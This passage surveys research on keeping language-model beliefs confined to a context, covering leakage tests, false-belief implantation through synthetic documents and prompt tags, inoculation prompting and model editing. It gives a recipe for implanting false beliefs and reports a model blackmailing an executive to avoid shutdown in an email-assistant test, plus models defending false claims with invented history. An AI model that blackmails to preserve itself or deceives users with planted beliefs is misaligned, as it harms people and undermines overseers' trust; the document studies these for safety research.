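Having a model read an author's opinions comes closer to testing leakage, because those opinions form a context and the later questions ask for the model's own position. Geng and colleagues used a few texts and ten questions, and compared the models' answers with and without the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Hiding those sentences should have reduced the shift in answers if the models were weighing the text as evidence. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 per cent of cases whether or not the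 sentences were hidden. DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell from 16.7 to 6.7 per cent when they were hidden. Grok 4, at least, seems to have picked up the general outlook of the text and answered accordingly.

Whether this counts as leakage depends on how the model interpreted the question. If it treated the text as a sign of whose opinions the user wanted, it was selecting a context, though on poor grounds. Researchers could find out by asking each question twice after the model reads the text, once about the author's view and once about the model's own. A model that keeps the two views separate should change only its answer about the author. Questions about gravity would make the result easier to interpret, because a novel is no evidence about real planets and should not change the model's own answers.

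The wording of a claim also affects whether it spreads. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false claims to 18 open models in 19 ways, then asked about both the false claim and the true one. They counted a model as accepting that London is the capital of France only if it also denied that Paris is. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive forms. Counterfactuals and reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive, which is desirable because those forms put the claim in a context other than reality.

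Newer commercial models also respond to a claim differently depending on who makes it. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) reports a preliminary test of six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, on accusations in the game Werewolf. The models became more suspicious of the accused when they trusted the accuser, though less so than earlier models did, and less suspicious when they distrusted the accuser. Models that discount unreliable speakers should be harder to mislead, but this test doesn't show how they would treat a novel, whose author isn't trying to deceive anyone.

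### Right about the rule, wrong about its consequences

A model can correctly answer a direct question about a context and still use knowledge from outside it when working out what follows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models asked to reason from a counterfactual premise often relied on their stored knowledge alone. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) included a prompt in which gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Models were asked how the force on a planet and its orbit would change if it moved to twice its distance from its star. The paper reports that even the best of 18 models tended to revert to real physics, but the evidence is weak because the study pooled this prompt with others and relied on a single model as judge.

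*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gives stronger evidence from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models read plain descriptions of a world in which every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent per second. They had to infer the rules, write them out precisely and use them to predict new cases. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model had treated energy as the thing that shrinks. In Zhang's world, a spring's 10-centimetre swing shrinks to 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. If energy shrank by 1 per cent per second instead, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres, because a spring's energy depends on the square of how far it swings.

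This doesn't happen in every strange world. In a simpler one, where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, none of 45 predictions had the right direction and the wrong size. The models also worked from their own statements of the rules, some of which were faulty, so some of the 23 errors may not be leakage from real physics. Asking the models to check their work helped little. In each world that Zhang tested, the models reported no error in at least two-thirds of their reviews of work that contained one.

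Errors in an unfamiliar context are often ordinary mistakes rather than leakage. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages with invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7 per cent of questions correctly about the original passages and 92.3 per cent about the altered ones. Across the nine models tested, only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the wrong answers caused by reasoning errors on altered passages were the real-world answer. Leakage may have been rare because an invented name gives a model little reason to recall a particular fact, whereas familiar laws of physics seem to apply to any spring. Accuracy was lowest when about half the details were invented and the rest were real, as in a novel set in a realistic London.

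In role-play, too, models can state a boundary but fail to keep to it. According to *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), most models correctly identify what a character can't know, then use that knowledge when they speak as the character. *CHARM* (2026) therefore tests the two abilities separately, using some questions about whether a historical figure would know a modern concept and others that ask the figure about the concept without mentioning the boundary.

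### Scoring a table of claims and contexts

A test for contexts can combine these methods. Like the probe for truth in a context, it would use a model trained on both laws of gravity, so that prompts need only name the world. Researchers write 20 versions of the prompt for each context. With each version they ask four questions, every one in its own copy of the conversation, and then check whether the four answers fit together. The consistency score for a context is

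consistency = (versions whose answers can all be true together) / (all versions).

For leakage, *When Context Misleads* offers a useful starting point. This benchmark (2026) teaches a model an artificial rule through examples in the prompt, then asks a question to which the real rule applies. It counts only answers that match one of the two rules, and its "Reality Rate" is the share of these that match the real one. The same idea works in both directions. If *N*(own) is the number of answers that are right for the context in question, and *N*(other) the number that would be right only in the other context, then

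leakage = *N*(other) / (*N*(own) + *N*(other)).

Only questions whose answers differ between the contexts count here. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Prompt asks about | Pull at twice the distance | Pull at three times the distance | Planet after a slight nudge | Dropped cup | Consistency | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | quarter 20 | ninth 19, other 1 | stays near its orbit 20 | falls 20 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
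| Real world, after a long discussion of the novel | quarter 17, eighth 3 | ninth 18, twenty-seventh 2 | stays 19, leaves 1 | falls 20 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Novel | eighth 19, quarter 1 | twenty-seventh 10, ninth 8, other 2 | leaves 6, stays 14 | falls 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the novel's row, 35 answers follow the novel's law and 23 follow the real one, so leakage is 23/58, or 0.40. The model would pass a test limited to the question about twice the distance, where it follows the novel's law 19 times out of 20 and leakage is 0.05. On the two consequences, where the model has to reason from the law rather than recite it, leakage is 22/38, or 0.58.

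The consistency score comes from comparing answers to the same version of the prompt, and the totals in the table don't show those comparisons. In this example, five of the 20 versions produced only the novel's answers, and one produced only the real world's answers. Those six sets are consistent, so the score is 6/20, or 0.30, although one of the six belongs to the wrong world. A model that ignored the novel would have perfect consistency in every row, and leakage of 1 in the last row. A model that kept the worlds apart but was bad at arithmetic would have low consistency and little leakage. Answers that fit neither world also need reporting, because a leakage score based on two usable answers out of 20 means very little.

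Some apparent leakage may only be a habit of wording. A model that always says a planet "stays near its orbit" would seem to apply real physics to the novel even if gravity played no part in its answer. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring how well models tell real things from fictional ones. It pairs each fictional river or mineral with a real one and subtracts the average probability of the answer "real" for the fictional items from the average for the real ones, so that a general preference for the word "real" cancels out. For the planet, researchers could ask whether it stays in half the questions and whether it leaves in the other half. They could also use a copy of the model that was never trained on the novel as a baseline for the real-world rows.

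The table should also include actions. In the novel's world, a model might have to choose a spacecraft engine that will work at twice the reference distance, from a list with one engine suited to each law. Its choice counts as leakage if the engine suits the real law, whatever the model says about gravity. The 20 versions of the prompt should differ in layout as well as wording. In the role-playing study, just rearranging the information in the prompt moved one model's result from 0 to 62 percentage points. Prompts in several languages would also be useful, since models don't always give the same answer in every language.

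## Training a belief to hold only in a stated context

Several of the tests described so far need a model trained on two laws of gravity, one for each world. Researchers can already implant a single false claim through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they train a model further on generated documents that treat the claim as true. They use it to study how a model behaves when it believes something false about its situation, or to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. They normally want the model to believe the claim in every context, so implanting a claim in only one context requires more than the usual method.

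### Implanting a claim with generated documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues give a detailed recipe in *Believe It or Not*:

1. They start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. For the inverse-cube law of gravity, the description has to settle whether the Earth's year changes length or something keeps it the same.
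2. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them once.
3. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document. The model reads the marker during training but doesn't learn to produce it.
4. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, much as in its original training.

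The documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens (words or word fragments) and cost about $80 to generate. Their variety matters more than their apparent authority. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at using the claim to reason about related subjects. Attributing the claim to famous experts instead of invented ones made no difference.

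### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's original training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others gave false accounts of earlier events or made plausible but false technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible claims, including the inverse-cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

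Belief depth is the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three tests. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The second, robustness, is whether the model keeps the belief under scrutiny and argument. The third uses truth probes to check whether the model represents the claim the same way it represents true statements.

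The researchers compared fine-tuning with two methods that need less computing: the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, and AlphaEdit, a program that directly changes the weights linking a subject to a fact about it. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a claim and leaving the rest. Prompted and fine-tuned models both used most claims in related tasks. But when told to answer from first principles because their training had included something false, prompted models often dropped the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it. Some fine-tuned models even tried to persuade a debate opponent that the claim was true. Even with longer reasoning, a model that began by assuming one version of a fact switched to the other in at most 10 per cent of cases.

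Implanted beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were the weakest. For most other claims, truth probes classified the implanted version as true and the original as false. Fine-tuning had largely replaced the old belief instead of confining the new one to a context.

### One law for solving problems, another for criticism

The gravity model comes closest in this study to a division between contexts. It used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the same law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false.

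The request to solve problems and the request for criticism were both about the real world. Someone who asks for a planet's orbit wants the same law as someone who asks for a review of a textbook. The result looks more like Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, which conflicted although they were all about one place, than like beliefs held in two separate contexts. In Elga and Rayo's access table, the row for solving problems would contain the cube law, and the row for finding errors would contain the square law.

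The request may have produced the difference by itself, because asking what is false implies that something is, and an inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate. Other results for the least plausible claims support this explanation. Models often failed to choose the implanted version when they saw full descriptions of both worlds side by side, and adding a prompt that asserted the implanted claim significantly weakened the belief. Each of these prompts draws attention to the claim itself, whereas a physics problem only requires the model to calculate with a law.

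The division is therefore probably an accident of how the model retrieves stored facts, though it might still be a regular one. Researchers could ask the model to criticise a text that states the real law. If the criticism rejects that law too, the request alone is enough to produce the objection. They could also ask for the criticism to include the pull at three times the distance and what happens to a nudged planet. Consistent inverse-square answers would show that a request for criticism gives the model access to a whole body of real physics, rather than only leading it to reject one sentence. Even so, the boundary would be in the wrong place, because the model would still use the false law in an engineer's calculation.

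### How an implanted claim spreads

An implanted claim is useful only if other beliefs change with it, and many did. For example, the gravity model gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, a question several steps away from the law of gravity. Models trained only on English documents believed their claims just as strongly when Slocum and colleagues questioned them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Training on varied documents can evidently make a model believe a claim in other languages too, which ordinary training text often fails to do.

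Spread of this kind is desirable within a context, but claims also turned up where they were irrelevant. One model, trained on false information about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when asked about choosing a career in health policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds signs of this inside models too. Fine-tuning on a false claim biases activations towards the claim's subject, and the bias shrinks when researchers use fewer documents or mix in unrelated text.

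The marker at the start of each document was meant to reduce these stray mentions, and it did. Since the marker always came first in training, the model could learn to raise the subject only after seeing it. But the model's belief in the claim, tested without the marker, remained about as strong. So a model can learn to mention a claim only after a marker without learning that the claim is true only where the marker appears.

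### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested more informative labels. One version put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Another added a summary of exactly which statements were false, and a third labelled each text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's belief in the least plausible claims but made little or no difference to the others. Yet when asked directly whether such a document was trustworthy, the model identified the warning and classified the contents as false.

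This suggests that training a model on a clearly labelled novel may not confine the novel's claims to the novel. Unlike the name of a microtheory in Cyc, the label did little to limit where the claims applied.

The researchers did prevent the belief when they replaced the documents with conversations, each beginning with a prompt that contained a description of the false world and an instruction to pretend it was real. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer believed the claims. The same instruction at the top of an ordinary document worked less well. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend made the model play a role, and that the training affected this role instead of the model's own beliefs.

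However, the prompt in these conversations contained the whole false description, so the model could answer by reading it, without needing to store the claims. The experiment shows that training on a pretence need not change a model's ordinary beliefs, but it does not show whether the weights can hold a false claim that the model uses only while pretending.

### A tag that makes any claim true

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger wanted to train one model to believe whatever a researcher wrote in its prompt, instead of fine-tuning a new model for each claim. They put a false claim inside a tag labelled "facts", follow it with a document that treats the claim as true, and train the model on the document. They repeat this for many claims, with up to about 500 documents for each. The model should learn a general rule that tagged claims are true.

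The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on claims it had never seen in training. One was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and the model might have to plan a trip to Canada's capital or estimate its height above sea level. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. The same program had generated the training and test claims. On claims from two public collections, the results were lower, at about 16 per cent after training on 100 claims and 60 per cent after 4,000.

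The trained model could generate false explanations to defend a claim. A related model, given a tag stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, was asked why Apple's own history gives a different place and date. Its answer attributed the confusion to a 2006 rebranding that never happened. But these beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. In a test where a user said twice that reliable sources disagreed, the Qwen model still maintained the claim in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Models fine-tuned on a single claim maintained it more often.

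Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they make it more likely to produce. At each position they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after a false claim in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after false claims and 0.010 after true ones, so the lens no longer distinguished them.

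This is suggestive, but the lens was a poor guide to individual beliefs, because a claim's count in the trained model was unrelated to how often the model defended that claim under challenge. Training also lowered the count for false statements placed in the prompt without a tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. It had weakened the models' response to falsehood in general, though the effect was much stronger inside the tag.

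Confining the false beliefs to the tag required training on examples where they should not hold, as well as on tagged documents. Models trained only on tagged documents accepted the false claims in 56 to 77 per cent of cases with no tag in the prompt, depending on the size of each training step. So Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, and trained the model to answer them as the original model would. They also chose a small enough step that belief in the claims without the tag stayed at its original level.

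Fine-tuning a model on a single false claim tends to make it credulous about other things, but the model trained with tags was less affected. Asked whether invented rivers, minerals and companies were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8 per cent. The average was 34 per cent for 25 models each fine-tuned on one false claim, and 12 per cent for the model trained with tags, even though it had seen far more false claims. All the models remained confident that real things were real. Perhaps a model that learns to link falsehoods to a tag is less likely to become credulous about other things, but the ordinary requests in its training may also have helped.

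### Optimising against the measure

The model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. To stop this, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that gave the model a reward of 1 if it acted on the tagged claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose further on several tests and matched that of ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on some of them.

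This reward is almost identical to the definition of belief used in the tests. Before the extra stage, a model's silence about the tag was some evidence that it regarded the claim as its own knowledge, because nothing in its training specifically rewarded that silence. After the stage, a model that had only learned not to mention the tag would score as well as one that believed the claim. The score became misleading in one unsuccessful run, where the model came to do almost no reasoning before it answered and its belief rate reached 100 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this problem and ran their main tests on different kinds of question, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

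The measure also penalises behaviour that is useful for containment. A model that answers "according to the facts provided, the capital is New York" has kept the claim attached to its source, as McCarthy's ist(*c*, *p*) does. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, mostly behaved this way. After training, it acted on about 90 per cent of the tagged claims, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time. This is a failure if the goal is sincere belief, but it may be the better result if the goal is a model that can work within a context and still identify which one it is using.

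A behavioral test also showed a gap between accepting a claim and being influenced by it. The 27-billion-parameter model played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Across four goals, it blackmailed the executive in 42 of 240 runs when the goal was an ordinary instruction in the prompt, and in 23 of 240 when the tag stated the same goal as a fact.

### Confining a habit to a prompt

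Research on unwanted habits also tests whether training can tie a behavior to a prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. They wanted it to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. Without that instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. The technique is called inoculation because it exposes the model to a trait during training so that the trait won't appear later.

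In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on this data without changes answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French otherwise. When the Spanish half included an instruction to speak Spanish and the French half had no instruction, the model answered new questions in French. The instruction kept one of two mutually exclusive habits from the same training data out of ordinary use.

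Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model of why this works. Training pushes a trait towards a level that depends on what it rewards and not on the prompt. In simplified form,

rise in the trait without the prompt = *k* (*T*\* − *T*₀),

where *T*\* is the level that training rewards, *T*₀ is the level the prompt already produces before training, and *k* is how far learning under that prompt carries over to others. If a model told to speak Spanish already does so nearly every time, *T*₀ is close to *T*\*, and there is little left to learn that could carry over.

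This would explain why pretending worked for Slocum and colleagues when warnings didn't. An instruction to pretend that gravity follows an inverse-cube law makes a model predict inverse-cube answers, while a warning that a document is fake gives no information about its contents. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues failed to inoculate a model with an arbitrary string of characters, or with a prompt that resembled a successful one but left out the unwanted behaviour. But the explanation is incomplete, because Sutradhar and Roger's tag stated each claim in full and the claims still leaked until the researchers added ordinary requests.

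A prompt that confines a trait to one context also preserves the trait there. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on training data that makes models identify as Adolf Hitler. When the inoculation prompt was restored, an inoculated model identified as Hitler in nearly 100 per cent of its answers, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without inoculation. The researchers call the result illustrative because the two inoculation prompts they tried had quite different effects.

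The trait's return under the original prompt is useful for contexts, because a claim about the novel should come back when somebody asks about the novel. But other prompts bring the trait back too. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model while training it to write insecure code, to keep it from misbehaving more widely. The prompt "You write secure code" could still trigger the wider misbehaviour. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found the same with prompts that negated the original, copied its structure or shared its keywords. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the suppressed behaviour returned more strongly the closer a prompt's activations were to those of the inoculation prompt, and that similarity between activations predicted this better than similarity between the texts.

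The boundary therefore seems to depend on how closely a prompt resembles the stated context. "This is not about the novel" means the opposite of "this is about the novel" but has almost the same wording. An invented word doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied unwanted behaviour to a made-up token and found that related prompts could produce the behaviour without the token. To narrow the trigger, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean training examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. Like the untagged requests that Sutradhar and Roger added, these examples show the model where the trait should not appear.

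### One claim under each tag

Sutradhar and Roger's model can treat gravity as following an inverse-cube law in one conversation and an inverse-square law in the next, but only because each prompt states the law. Its weights store a tendency to treat tagged claims as true. For contexts to keep stored beliefs apart, both claims must come from the weights, and the prompt must indicate only which context applies.

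A direct test would teach a model a claim under one tag and its negation under another. Suppose that documents under tag A describe an invented river that flows north, and documents under tag B describe the same river flowing south. Neither tag mentions the river. Researchers would do this for hundreds of invented subjects, assigning the two versions of each claim to the tags at random, so that neither tag comes to mean "the opposite of whatever seems likely". They would then ask about the river in five kinds of prompt:

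| Prompt | Answer if the claims are contained | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tag A | north | south, or a mixture |
| Tag B | south | north, or a mixture |
| Neither tag | the model doesn't know | a confident answer |
| Both tags | the two accounts disagree | one answer, perhaps from the tag that comes last |
| Tag A, replaced by tag B midway | north, then south | north throughout |

The first two rows give a simple measure,

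separation = P(north | A) − P(north | B),

which is 1 if the tag fully determines the answer and 0 if it has no effect. If the model answers "north" in 95 per cent of cases under A and 15 per cent under B, separation is 0.80. The third row needs more care. A model in which both claims leak equally would answer "north" half the time with no tag, and so would a model that was guessing. Researchers would have to compare how often it admits ignorance about this river and about one that never appeared in its training. In the last row, the model's earlier answer is still in the prompt, so a failure there but not in a fresh conversation would suggest that the model is copying itself.

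The questions should also require the model to use the claim. For example, if a river flows north under tag A and south under tag B, a question could ask whether a log dropped from a bridge will drift towards a mill north of it. Since text that resembles a trigger seems to set it off too, some prompts should deny that tag A applies or merely quote the tag.

Tan and colleagues ran a similarly structured experiment on habits. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals after "You are Alice", in Spanish after "You are Bob", and in ordinary English when told it was a helpful assistant. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of the names as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" kept the model from learning Spanish as a general habit about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. Training can therefore turn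 a name that means nothing at first into a context that confines a habit, though not reliably. But capitals and Spanish don't contradict each other, and neither has consequences that a model could get wrong, as it could with the river.

The results on leakage suggest that the two-tag model would also need training questions that show it how the tags work, including some questions with no tag. Researchers should supply these questions for only some of the rivers, then test the model on the others, which it would know only from documents. Otherwise the model might score well by memorising the right response to each prompt.

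Once the model can separate claims about invented subjects by tag, the two laws of gravity would be a harder test, because the inverse-cube law conflicts with the physics the model has already learned. When a prompt has neither tag, the correct answer is the real law, and any increase in inverse-cube answers over the original model is leakage.

The last step is to change one of the beliefs. Researchers would train the model on new documents under tag A in which the river flows east, then repeat all the questions. Only the answers under A should change. A few documents might leave the belief under B intact, while the thousands needed for a firm belief might erase it. Researchers should therefore test B at several points during the retraining and compare the model with a copy that received the same amount of training on an unrelated subject.

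## Keeping contexts in separate parameters or in an outside knowledge base

Training a model on new documents under one tag may damage what it learned under another, because the same weights store both. Engineers can avoid this by storing each context in separate parameters or in a knowledge base outside the model. They can then change one context without changing the others, but the system needs a way to select which context to use for each question.

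### A memory beside the model

The first designs of this kind were meant to correct outdated facts. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) built SERAC, an editor that leaves the original model unchanged and stores each correction as text. A small scope classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of each stored correction, and SERAC selects the correction with the highest probability. If that probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers the question using that correction. Otherwise the original model answers without any correction.

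Suppose the original model answers that Theresa May is the British prime minister, and the memory contains the correction "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A user asks which country Boris Johnson leads. If the classifier scores this question 0.8, the second model receives the correction and answers "the UK". If the classifier scores it 0.4, the question goes to the original model, which lacks the correction. The classifier can also send a question to the second model when the correction doesn't apply. "Who was prime minister in 2017?" closely resembles the correction, and if the classifier scores it 0.7, the second model may well answer "Boris Johnson", although the original model would have been right.

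Mitchell and colleagues measured both kinds of error. On question answering, the classifier recognised 98.5 per cent of simple rewordings of a correction but only 85.5 per cent of questions that took some reasoning to connect with it. It correctly left out 96.7 per cent of similar-looking questions that the correction did not affect, but that figure fell to 70.6 per cent in a fact-checking task. One hard example in that task paired a claim about American football teams between 1995 and 2017 with a correction about 1995 to 2018. The two differ only in period, which is a difference of context, and a classifier that goes by general resemblance will easily miss it.

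Using the memory for an irrelevant question usually produces a wrong answer, because the second model has little information beyond the correction it is given. It answered 98.7 per cent of the harder relevant questions correctly but only 4 to 12 per cent of irrelevant ones. The method added little running time or memory use. With ten corrections stored, a question outside their scope took 92 milliseconds instead of 87, and memory use rose from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes.

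Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, put the second memory inside the model. They copy one weight matrix *W* from a fairly late layer and train only the copy, *W*′, on the corrections. To choose between them, the router calculates

score(*x*) = ‖*a*(*x*) · (*W*′ − *W*)‖,

where *a*(*x*) is the list of activations that the matrix receives. The score is the size of the difference that the edited copy would make to this input. Training pushes it up for corrected questions and down for unrelated ones, and the threshold is the lowest score of any stored correction. If the threshold is 12, a question that scores 15 goes through the copy. A rewording that scores 11 goes through the original matrix and gets the old answer.

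After 1,000 corrections, LLaMA-2-7B gave the new answer to 77 per cent of the corrected questions and 72 per cent of rewordings, and its answers to unrelated test questions all stayed the same. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of training that separates the scores, only 72 per cent of the unrelated answers stayed the same. A version with several side memories averaged 73 per cent across the three measures after 3,000 corrections, and perfect routing would have raised that to 82 per cent. A quarter of the corrections would still have failed with perfect routing, so routing errors caused only some of the failures.

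### Successors to SERAC and WISE

Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, because *MEMOIR* (2025) and *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) report editors that hold up far better as corrections accumulate. HoReN stores a key for each correction, made from the model's activations, and matches a new question's activations to the keys by direction alone. Before matching, it moves the question's activations slightly towards the keys they most resemble, which raised success on rewordings from 33 to 93 per cent in one test. Fang and colleagues prove that repeating the standard form of this step makes every question, even an unrelated one, settle at a point within the range of the stored keys, so they take a single small step.

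| Editor and test | Corrections | Corrected questions | Rewordings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 15,000 | 43% | 41% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 87% | 78% | 98% |
| HoReN | 50,000 | over 89% | over 89% | over 89% |
| HoReN, unrelated questions about the same subjects | 500 to 3,000 | 99% | 75–77% | 63–68% |

The last row matters most for contexts. In the usual test, the unrelated questions concern other people and places, so they are easy to tell from the corrections. The gravity novel and the real world, however, share nearly all their subjects. A question about a real planet's orbit is much closer to the novel's physics than to a question about a football club. On such closely related questions, HoReN changed a third or more of the answers that should have stayed the same, which Fang and colleagues partly blame on the test's untidy wording. HoReN also has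 no way to mark two contradictory claims as each right in its own context. If a new correction contradicts a stored one with a similar key, HoReN keeps both and later uses the one with the closer key. Fang and colleagues leave conflicts over time to future work.

Other recent editors improve different parts of the design. *REPAIR* (2025) checks corrections in a side memory and removes those with too many errors. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), on questions about images, still follows SERAC's plan of retrieving a stored correction and then separately checking whether it applies.

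*LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives every correction its own small set of added weights and compresses each set as much as it can while still passing a test. About 80 per cent of corrections still passed at the strongest compression. The method needed 5.2 times less memory than storing the full sets and still worked after 50,000 corrections. However, Yu and colleagues supplied the right set of weights for each question in these tests. The results therefore show that storing corrections separately takes a manageable amount of memory, but they don't show whether the method could select the right set itself.

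Separate storage also makes a change easy to undo. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) freeze each correction's weights after training and use them only when a question's activations lie close to a stored key. Deleting the key disables the correction and restores the original behaviour, since nothing else has changed. Their experiments used older, small models.

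### Training chosen text into chosen weights

Editors add a few facts at a time. A whole novel, or a body of political opinion, would need a larger share of the model, and the model would have to learn to keep it there. Ordinary training adjusts any weight that would reduce the prediction error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this by attaching a mask *m* to each training example. At a chosen layer, the activations *h* become

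*h*′ = *m* · *h* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*h*),

where stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but blocks the signal that tells earlier weights how to change. The model's output for that example is the same as before, and learning takes place only through the parts where *m* is 1.

Cloud and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that compresses each picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

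Results for language were less clean. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology to a small region and then deleted the region. Prediction error rose by 1.69 on specialist biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, which the deletion was meant to leave unaffected. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two specialist examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text. The specialist knowledge was more concentrated in the region than ordinary language was, but the rest of the model had also come to rely on the region.

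Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed this with a different masking scheme. Training on text meant for the reserved part uses all the model's weights but updates only the reserved ones. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. This resembles inheritance in Cyc, because the reserved part can draw on general knowledge that doesn't depend on the reserved part.

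They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the language to confine, and deliberately left some Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much Spanish reached the general weights, they calculated

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens).

In one run, the general weights learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. In a second experiment, a model with 254 million parameters learned from Wikipedia with biology confined to a small part of its weights. It took 5 to 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. After that part was deleted, the model needed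 350 steps of retraining to recover its biology, compared with 50 for a model that had biology suppressed after ordinary training.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives reason for caution about generalising from this. It used masks like those of Cloud and colleagues to confine text that the model saw repeatedly. The model's general ability suffered even before anything was deleted, and deletion harmed it further. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks.

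Unlabelled text tends to be handled by the part that already handles similar text, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one number in the activations, "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number. Absorption helps when the aim is to remove everything about biology, but it could be harmful for contexts, because unlabelled text about real gravity might end up in the part reserved for the novel. None of these experiments shows whether this would happen, since Spanish stories don't contradict English ones and biology doesn't contradict history.

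### Modules that an operator can leave out

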